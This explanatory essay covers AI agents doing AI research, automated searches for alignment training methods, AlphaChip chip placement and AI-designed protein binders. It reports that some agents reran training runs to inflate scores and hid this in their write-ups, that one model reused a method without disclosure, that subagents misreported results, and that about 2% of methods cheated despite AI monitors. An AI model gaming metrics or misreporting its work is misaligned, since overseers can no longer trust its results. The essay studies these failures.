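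For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits, and web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. People set the question and the budget, but the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human researchers. But they gave up on these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge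 leap".

The two agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the reviews, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. One agent produced a small result that interested the reviewers. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, and the agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect. A person could have assigned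 that experiment as a bounded subproblem.

The study is limited to two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar results, although that agent used up its model budget in just over two days.

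*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which the models had a score to improve. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

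On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Fable's technique brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

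This is the selection effect again. People couldn't have seen it from the final scores and had to compare the runs and read the notes to find out how much of the gain was real. Owen and Bye point out that the need for such checks reduces the value of handing over the research. A protocol could have prevented some of this by requiring a full list of runs and a retest of the winner with fresh seeds.

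The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra partly rebuilt the human method without disclosing this and got the highest AI score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several poor results. Neither matched the original, so part of the difficulty was in implementing a known idea.

| | Wen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | Owen and Bye |
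|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Raise one score for weak-to-strong training | Answer an open question in a publishable paper | Invent a technique that beats a strong baseline |
| AI models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol in a repeat | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Resources | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 | Six days and $3,000 for model use per question, plus GPUs | 3,000 GPU-hours per model |
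| Human standard | Two people tuning old methods for a week | A leading conference | A recent published invention |
| Result | 0.97, against 0.23 for people | Both papers rejected | At most 15% of the human gain |

The human standard that the agents were measured against may explain these results better than whether people fixed the metric, since Epoch AI's agents had a metric and still did badly. The weak-to-strong agents had to beat a score of 0.23, which left a lot of room for improvement, while Epoch AI's agents started from a strong method and had to match a successful invention. Nobody knows how the weak-to-strong agents would have compared with a human team that spent months inventing new methods.

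The models differed as well. The oldest, Opus 4.6, had the most impressive result, so a lack of general ability probably doesn't explain the later models' weaker results. But according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test. The company Prime Intellect found that even on a fixed metric, models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None of them produced a fundamentally new method.

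The three studies agree most clearly that agents could write the code, manage the computers and run large numbers of experiments, which is most of the labour in a sweep or an ablation. The agents were weaker at deciding what would count as good evidence, judging when to abandon an idea, and reporting when a result was due to luck. People can settle much of this in a protocol before the work starts, but they can also fail to foresee a lot, as the hacks in the weak-to-strong study show.

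Researchers could measure how much the protocol itself contributes by giving the same model the same question and budget twice, once with a protocol written by people and once without. None of these studies made that comparison. The answer may also change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the evaluation organisation METR in November 2026 that the abilities AI needs for such research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

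## AI-designed training methods inside a human-built pipeline

A training method shapes the behaviour of every model trained with it, so an AI that designs one affects models more directly than an AI that only measures a setting. Researchers have delegated this kind of design work to AI since at least 2023, starting with small components.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and someone has to write the formula for that reward. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write it for simulated robots. People supplied the simulator, a description of each task and a measure of success. GPT-4 wrote several reward formulas as code, then revised them based on how well robots trained on each one performed. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks.

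Another small component is the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. A common one for language models is direct preference optimization (DPO). Suppose people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for a prompt $x$. Let $\pi$ be the model's probability of giving an answer, $\pi_0$ the same probability before training, and $\beta$ a constant. Then

$$z=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

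measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which falls steadily as $z$ rises. Lu, Holt and colleagues, in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), had a language model propose replacements for this function and tested each one by training with it. Their main discovery was

$$\ell(z)=\big(1-\sigma(20z)\big)\log(1+e^{-z})+\sigma(20z)\,e^{-z},\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

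The loss performed well even on tasks not used in the search. But it rises as the model improves between about $z=-0.12$ and $z=0.07$. Training starts at $z=0$, so at first the loss pushes the model slightly towards the worse answer. This behaviour is visible in a plot of the function but not in a benchmark score.

### The frame and the slot

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues delegated a much larger component, the whole training method, to AI. People built the rest of the pipeline. They chose ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and for each one they chose a small open model that showed it and three to five public benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the benchmark provoked the relevant behaviour.

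A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's raw score (the baseline) and a perfect one, similar to the PGR in the weak-to-strong study. For example, one hallucination benchmark had a baseline of 0.577, so a method that raised the raw score to 0.789 would close half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gets $(0.9\times0.9\times0.1)^{1/3}\approx0.43$, although the ordinary average is 0.63. If the raw score on any one benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

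A capability gate rejects methods that make the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Each failure also has a held-out benchmark that file permissions prevent the agents from reading. The agents may not train the model on benchmark data or copy answers from stronger models, including themselves.

Within these limits, the agents could choose the loss, the training data and any other change to the model, as long as training took no more than about 30 minutes on one GPU. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from other AI agents' survey of published methods and shared their results on a forum.

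Before training, an agent had to write a short paper that explained its method and contained no results. The system then froze the paper so the agent couldn't invent a better explanation afterwards. One AI monitor checked each method's code against rules that people had written, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

The agents' winning method for deception on the model Gemma-2-2B collects the model's answers to neutral questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. Without this training, the model might answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but answer Sydney when a document claims that it is. The training could also teach the model to contradict whatever a user adds, so the method includes pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement in them is true or false. The model has to correct the false statement and accept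 the true one, which it can do only by responding to whether the statement is true.

### Results on ten failures

The agents found methods that improved the score for every failure, though by very different amounts. These are the shares of the gap that Chen and colleagues report for the best methods:

| Alignment failure | Behaviour in these tests | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
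| Deception | Saying something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
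| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

On the held-out tests, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, although the largest had only 14 billion parameters. The hidden benchmarks used new scenarios, subjects or formats, but Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the underlying mechanism the same. The deception test, for instance, doesn't show whether a model that resists pressure to lie will also refuse a plain instruction to lie.

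Petri was a tougher test. In this tool, an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The methods reduced the rating for almost every failure and conversation length. In three-turn conversations, the average rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way to the safest rating, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The scales measure different things, but a team that saw only the benchmark figure would probably expect the model to be more honest than it was.

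The Petri results also gave little reason to prefer the winner to an average method. For deception, a mid-ranked method was rated 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7, but the difference was within the margin of error. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. This is weak evidence at most, because only four methods were tested for each of the two failures, but it is consistent with a selection effect, in which the best of many noisy scores looks better than it is.

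### Thirty ideas from people

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each and working under the same rules as the agents. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

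The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods per failure. The scoring rule makes this a serious disadvantage, because an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but slightly worsens a third scores zero. Someone who can run the experiment will notice the decline and adjust the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability gate and scored above zero.

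The agents' advantage seems to come more from testing than from better first ideas. On jailbreaks, they searched for 14.5 hours before any of their methods beat an idea a person submitted untested. On deception, this took 9.7 hours, and the best human and AI methods were both based on training the model to stick to its own honest answers.

One of Anthropic's published comparisons makes the difference between the AI agents and people look larger than it is. The agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but the 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method scored only 20% higher than the best human one.

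The agents' ability to test so many methods is still an advantage, and it is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, plus the GPUs, and could test a long series of ideas, while the eight hours a researcher spends on one untested idea cost $1,200.

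### Where the human contribution lies

To test whether people could help the agents by telling them where to start, Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with a human idea and 30 that began without one. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully, but could abandon it if something else worked better. The two groups performed about equally well.

Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either. In a test on jailbreaks, this made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, most methods came from the same family of techniques, with or without human ideas.

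Every search drew on published human research, so the result doesn't mean that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. A person's extra suggestion made little difference to agents that had already read the literature and could test its ideas. The experiment didn't cover a researcher who follows the results and intervenes during the search, which is how people usually supervise a project.

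People's choice of tests mattered far more. The same agents that found general improvements with the full set of tests found narrow tricks when they had only one. A team of agents working on prompt injection with a single benchmark closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but just 2% on a second, and on a third the model became worse than before training. Three larger teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each, and their best methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they hadn't used.

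The agents also needed a rule against methods that make the model refuse too much, because a model that refuses nearly everything gets an excellent jailbreak score. In the runs that used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that failed an over-refusal check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case across the jailbreak runs, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

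In a week-long search, twelve agents tried to improve a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The highest-scoring submission got 48 points on a combined scale, but a check for over-refusal rejected it, and the best submission to pass got 22. Without that check, the search would have favoured a less helpful model whose score looked like a major advance in safety.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. In April, Wen and colleagues similarly argued that the bottleneck in such research was moving to the design of evaluations. The August results support the first two parts of Chen and colleagues' proposal but provide little evidence for the third, because nobody compared the agents' methods with versions refined by people.

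People set the goal, decided to treat the failures separately and wrote the acceptance test. They delegated nearly all of the invention within each part to AI. This works well as long as their tests capture what they care about, but any gap in the tests also leaves a gap in the overall design.

### How large should the slot be?

People can also limit which methods the AI may design. Chen and colleagues tested this on sycophancy. Agents with a free choice of method closed 26.4% of the gap. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, closed 4.5%, even though they could create any data the rules allowed. Adding a technique that trains the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised the result to 18.7%.

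The rest of the improvement seems to come mainly from activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to sycophancy and pushes the model away from it. The winning method steered a copy of the model this way, then trained the original to imitate the copy. Each version of the experiment was run only once, so the exact differences may not replicate, but a narrow slot clearly can exclude the methods that work best.

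Asking for novelty is a less restrictive way to influence the design. In two further searches, an AI judge approved only methods it considered surprising given the existing literature. The resulting methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as those from an unrestricted search. In the Petri audits, the new method for reducing power seeking was much safer than the earlier one, but the new method for reducing sycophancy was barely better than no training.

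### Training data for a stronger model

The main experiments used a strong AI to improve much weaker ones, but developers may eventually want a current model to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried a modest version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general ability. The checkpoint had been trained on some alignment-related data but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

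Sonnet 5 had a much narrower role than the agents in the main experiments. It could create training data, but people kept the training method fixed to make each attempt quick and cheap. It had to address all ten failures together, since a fix for one can make another worse. The system rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

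In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. For comparison, Tülu 3's openly documented training used about 300,000 pairs of answers, and Llama 2-Chat's used over 1.4 million human comparisons. Anthropic describes the new dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure.

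That figure comes from work on ten failures, while production training has to cover much more, and Chen and colleagues caution that their finding doesn't apply to alignment overall. In the main experiments, Petri served as an independent check on methods that the agents had developed using other benchmarks. Here, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, and that score was also the basis of the comparison with the released model. A fresh audit by a different tool would have been a fairer test. No one checked whether the improvement survives the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model goes through.

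Even so, delegating training data has the advantage that people can read it. At one minute per example, a person could get through all 2,400 in a 40-hour week. They might not foresee everything the model would learn from the examples, but they could reject any that teach something they don't want. Reading a new loss function takes more expertise, and reading a model's altered parameters is practically impossible.

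### What passed the gate

In all ten main runs, the winning method passed the capability gate but made the model worse at following instructions, which users would probably notice. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. A model that had fully followed 70% of a set of detailed instructions would fully follow about 60%.

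The methods passed because the gate was lenient. It tested each model on 200 prompts, calculated a 95% confidence interval for the score, and rejected a method only if the trained model's interval lay entirely below the original model's. Each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a method could fail only if the score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. This rule in effect doubles the uncertainty of a single score, but the uncertainty in the difference between two scores is only about 1.4 times as large. An ordinary significance test would therefore have flagged drops of more than about 8 or 9 points, including the five largest.

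All ten scores fell, which is further evidence that the loss is real. If the methods had no effect and the runs were independent, this would happen only about one time in a thousand. Some runs shared a starting model, however, so they weren't fully independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their gate can rule out a collapse but can't show that capabilities are unchanged. Anthropic nevertheless announced that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

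Instruction-following plausibly suffers because resisting pressure, hidden commands and disguised requests all require a model to ignore part of what it reads, and a model can easily learn to ignore too much. To prevent this, the agent that designed the winning deception method included examples of harmless instructions for the model to obey, but the drop in that run was still among the five largest. People could fix the gate with more prompts and a better statistical test, but they would then have to judge for themselves how much helpfulness to give up for a safer model, because no benchmark can determine that.

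### Cheating and the limits of review

Chen and colleagues had AI monitors read the full record of each attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). One of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became the method the researchers reported.

The true rate could be higher, because the monitors count only the cheating they detect. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that they caught most of it, since Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal its plans to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning may not. The monitors are also Claude models, so they may share some of the agents' blind spots.

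People can't check everything at this scale. Reading 1,601 short papers at ten minutes each would take 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The methods also became more complex during each run, but the more complex methods scored little or no better than simpler ones from the same stage. If middling methods do as well as the winners in an audit, a team could choose a simpler method that it understands and lose very little.

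The records of such runs are hard to interpret, even for people who have time to read them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes three cases in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The metrics also often failed to reflect what the task was meant to achieve.

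### Failures that nobody has measured

Chen and colleagues argue that their set-up is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark tests whether a fix works. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that people can't supervise well, where AI could lead people to believe a dangerous system is safe even without intending sabotage. Benchmarks avoid some of this problem by moving human judgement to an earlier stage, when someone still has to decide which failures to measure.

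The agents can't fix a failure that has no benchmark. Some failures are too new to have one, and others were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. The study also excluded rare failures by design, because it used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 0.9, to leave room for improvement. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in 10,000, a test of that size would miss it about 98% of the time, leaving the agents with a perfect score and nothing to improve.

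Chen and colleagues changed the paper's title from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* to reflect this limit. In the conclusion, they also changed "preserving general capabilities" to "largely preserving". The main results are the same in both versions, and the original abstract already restricted its forecast to well-characterized failures. The new title is more accurate because the agents depended on people having already identified each failure, described it precisely and built several ways to measure it.

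## Chip floorplans and designed proteins

Engineers in other fields also use AI to design parts of systems that people have planned. Chip designers specify a circuit and let an AI arrange some of its components. Protein engineers choose a molecule to block or activate and let an AI propose a protein that attaches to it. Both groups have tests that alignment researchers mostly lack, although chip designers have argued for years about what their tests prove.

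### Placing the macros

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks, each with its own job, such as controlling memory. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A good placement keeps the wires short, leaves enough room to route them, and lets signals arrive on time. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reports that human designers at Google worked on placements for months, waiting up to 72 hours for commercial design software to evaluate each attempt.

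Their alternative, which Google later named AlphaChip, learns by trial and error. It places one macro at a time on a grid, largest first. A simple routine then treats the wires as springs to find rough positions for clusters of standard cells. Only after all this does AlphaChip receive a reward,

$$R=-\text{wirelength}-\lambda\times\text{congestion}-\gamma\times\text{density}.$$

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the worst tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.01 in the paper. Wirelength is an estimate, because the wires have no routes yet. For each group of connected points $(x_i,y_i)$, it is essentially half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around them:

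$$(\max x_i-\min x_i)+(\max y_i-\min y_i).$$

A wire that joins the points (1,1), (4,3) and (2,6) needs a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so its estimated length is 8.

The weighted sum of the three quantities is called the proxy cost because it stands in for the speed, power use and area of the finished block, which are what engineers care about. AlphaChip needs tens of thousands of examples to learn from, so the score must take only milliseconds to compute.

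People fixed nearly everything else in advance. They supplied the list of components and connections, the outline of the block, the positions of its inputs and outputs, and a limit on density. Afterwards they locked the macros in place and had commercial software position the standard cells and measure the result. The layout was unusable if the slowest signal was much more than 150 trillionths of a second late or if congestion exceeded 1%.

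Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. After training for 48 hours on 20 other blocks, AlphaChip took up to six hours to lay out each of the five. They describe the layouts as better than or comparable to human ones on every key metric. In their table, the slowest signal was less late than in the human layout on all five blocks, but total lateness across signals was greater on three.

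### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics mainly doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods such as simulated annealing, which starts from any layout and makes random moves and swaps. It keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. In 2022, a second team at Google reported that a well-implemented version of simulated annealing beat AlphaChip. Google refused to publish the team's paper, and an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support its conclusions.

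Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published an outside replication of AlphaChip in 2023. Google had released only part of its code and none of the TPU blocks, so they reverse-engineered the missing pieces and used public circuits. Annealing and commercial software both did better than AlphaChip. That September, *Nature* added a note to the original paper warning that its performance claims were under investigation.

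*Nature* removed the note a year later and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Google DeepMind announced the addendum in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, where it also released a version of AlphaChip already trained on TPU blocks.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) finds the addendum of little use because it gives results for only one more secret TPU block. Markov argues that the proxy cost ignores timing, that the original comparisons used weak versions of the rival methods, and that nobody outside Google could reproduce the results. Markov also objects that Google's code used component positions from commercial software, which Google's paper had not disclosed.

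In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego team had not run their method. They said the replication had skipped the practice phase, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested on circuits for older manufacturing technologies. They also disclosed a blind study from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, and tied on the remaining blocks. Software licences prevented them from publishing the full comparison.

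The dispute has also been personal. Markov's critique cites fraud allegations from a lawsuit by an engineer Google had fired. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and quote a sworn declaration that the engineer admitted having no evidence for the suspicion. They add that Markov co-wrote one of the two studies his critique relies on, worked for a company that sells competing software, and disclosed neither. They also say *Nature*'s editors concluded that little in the paper needed correcting.

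Cheng and colleagues answered most of the technical objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They started from Google's practised version, collected experience with ten times as many processes as before, doubled the recommended training, and added circuits for a modern technology. They tested three circuits in three technologies each:

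- Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and usually needed less wire, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in more than half.
- Human experts did better than AlphaChip overall in five of the six cases with the larger circuits.
- Commercial software produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine.
- On one circuit, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900 and the commercial software fewer than three.

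The new replication also weakened one of the earlier complaints, because it found no benefit from the undisclosed starting positions. In the first replication, they had shortened the wiring by up to 10%.

The most useful result for anyone who delegates design work is that a lower proxy cost did not always mean less lateness. On the four-core BlackParrot processor, in the oldest of the three technologies, annealing achieved the lowest proxy cost of any method but the worst total lateness, about 3,000 nanoseconds. The human expert's layout had the highest proxy cost and the least total lateness, about 320 nanoseconds.

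Cheng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation $\tau$ between proxy cost and final measures of quality across 30 AlphaChip layouts of another processor. Ignoring ties, the layout with the lower proxy cost in a random pair is also better on the final measure with probability $(1+\tau)/2$. For the length of the finished wiring, $\tau$ was 0.40, so the layout with the lower proxy cost is better 70% of the time. For the timing of the slowest signal, $\tau$ was 0.05, so it is better only 52.5% of the time.

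Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the first replication because it left out layouts with a high proxy cost. Leaving these out does tend to weaken a correlation. But an optimizer soon moves past the bad layouts and must then choose among good ones, where the proxy gives almost no information about timing.

As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outside group that had published a reproduction of the original claims. For *Updates Spark Uproar*, its 2024 article on the addendum, Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks and didn't get them. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the magazine that people can't say the claims are wrong, but that Google could have published such results. The public evidence now favours the critics on whether AlphaChip is generally better than older methods. It may still work well on TPU blocks,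 which resemble those it was trained on.

Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip supplied 10 layouts for one TPU generation, 15 for the next and 25 for the one after that. Engineers could measure each layout before manufacture and reject it if it was poor, so Google's chips didn't depend on whether AlphaChip was better than other methods. Testing a part shows whether it is good enough to use, but judging whether the AI was worth using requires a fair comparison with the best alternative.

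### From one step to a whole chip

Researchers in 2026 have largely accepted the criticism of the proxy. Ruogu Chen (2026), in *PPAPlace*, cites a benchmark in which estimated wirelength barely correlated with final timing, and all six AI methods tested produced worse chips than a conventional baseline. Chen instead trains a model to predict a chip's final measurements from the positions of its macros and standard cells. The model learns from timing and other results measured after software plans rough routes for the wires. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts.

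*See it to Place it* (2026) still defends wirelength, because timing and power also depend on every later design step and so don't clearly measure the placement alone. But AI placement can now do well on the final measurements too. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) reports the best timing on all eight of its test designs, with 58% less total lateness on average than the strongest rival on each design.

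Companies are also delegating much larger parts. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in its own chip, Jalapeño, and it has also tested them on designing a processor core from a specification. Architect Labs announced in August that two people had written the specification for an AI chip called Redwood and its AI had done the rest of the design and verification in under two weeks. At the time, Redwood was running on reprogrammable hardware, which lets engineers test a design before paying to manufacture it. The founders of AlphaChip have started a company called Ricursive. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that it is worth $4 billion.

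In macro placement, people define the circuit and the AI decides where its pieces go. The AI decides much more in a chip like Redwood, where people control the specification and the AI makes most of the decisions below it. This makes verification far more important, and the same AI system produced that too.

### Designing a protein that binds

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, for example to stop a virus from entering a cell. People pick the target and usually the site, a small patch on the target's surface. This takes biological judgement, because the binder must be able to reach the site, and attaching there must do something useful.

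In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson, Juergens and colleagues used a generative model to design the backbone of a protein that fits the site. The model starts with a random cloud of positions and gradually removes the noise. A second model chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone. A third, AlphaFold 2, predicts the structure of the binder together with its target, and the researchers discard designs whose predicted structure doesn't match the intended one. They then produce the remaining proteins in bacteria and measure whether they attach to the target.

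The usual measure of how tightly a binder attaches is its dissociation constant, $K_D$. At a binder concentration $C$, the share of target molecules with a binder attached is

$$\frac{C}{C+K_D}.$$

A binder with a $K_D$ of 10 nanomolar occupies half its targets at a concentration of 10 nanomolar and 90% at 90 nanomolar. A smaller $K_D$ therefore means tighter binding, and many drugs need one in the nanomolar range or below.

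Progress has been fast. In 2022, researchers using older software had to test at least 15,000 designs per target, and far fewer than 1% worked. RFdiffusion raised the hit rate to 19% across five targets, with fewer than a hundred designs for each. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo had hit rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets, but found nothing for an eighth. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reports rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target, with nanomolar binding. *BoltzGen* (2025) reports nanomolar binders for six of nine targets unlike any with a known bound structure, after testing at most 15 designs of each type per target. The studies count hits differently, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

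Antibodies are harder to design than small binders. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery reports that about 16% of its designs attached to their targets. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one hit for half of them. If every design had an independent 16% chance, 20 designs would produce at least one hit

$$1-0.84^{20}\approx 97\%$$

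of the time. The actual share was much lower, probably because the model does well on some targets and badly on others. Cheap failures therefore help less than the average hit rate suggests, since another twenty attempts by the same model may fail for the same reason.

### When a good binder fails in the body

The laboratory test measures attachment to one purified target. In a living body, the binder may also attach to some of the thousands of other proteins it encounters. The kidneys can remove a small protein within hours, and the immune system may attack one it has never encountered. A binder can also activate a receptor that it was supposed to block.

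Neo-2/15, which Silva and colleagues designed with earlier software in 2019, imitates an immune signalling protein that helps the body fight cancer. It bound the intended receptors tightly. In mice it worked better against tumours than the natural protein, was less toxic, and caused no detectable immune reaction. The company Neoleukin tested a version in a first human trial but stopped developing it in 2022.

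A part can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause serious harm, as happened with TGN1412, an antibody developed without AI. It was supposed to bind and activate a receptor on immune cells, and it did. In 2006, doctors gave it to six healthy volunteers at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. Within hours, all six had a severe immune reaction and needed intensive care. Researchers later found that some of the relevant immune cells in the test monkeys lacked the receptor.

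### What makes a part safe to delegate

Delegation works best in these fields when the part has a narrow interface, meaning that it affects the rest of the system in only a few known ways. A macro placement is a list of positions that affects the rest of the chip through timing, power, area and wiring, all of which engineers can measure. A binder also has a narrow interface in a test tube, where it either attaches to the target or doesn't. Its interface in the body is much wider, so a good laboratory result predicts little about its safety as a drug.

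The test also has to be independent of the designer. AlphaChip learns from the proxy cost, but separate software measures the finished layout, which is how researchers discovered that the proxy was poor. BindCraft adjusts its designs until AlphaFold 2 predicts good binding, so a high AlphaFold score is weak evidence that they work. Its developers recheck the designs with a version of AlphaFold that was not trained on pairs of proteins, but the laboratory result is far more convincing because it doesn't rely on a prediction.

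Failures must also be minor enough that people can keep trying. A rejected layout wastes some computing time and a failed binder wastes a little DNA, but a mistake in a manufactured chip can be very expensive. Goldie and colleagues recall that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after they beat human layouts on the metrics.

If a part meets all three conditions, people hardly need to understand it. Nobody has to explain why a macro belongs in one corner, as long as the measurements cover everything the chip needs from the layout. Alignment components meet the conditions to very different degrees:

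| Component | Narrow interface | Independent test | Cheap failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma | Yes, one fixed statement | Yes, the proof checker | Yes, until a design relies on it |
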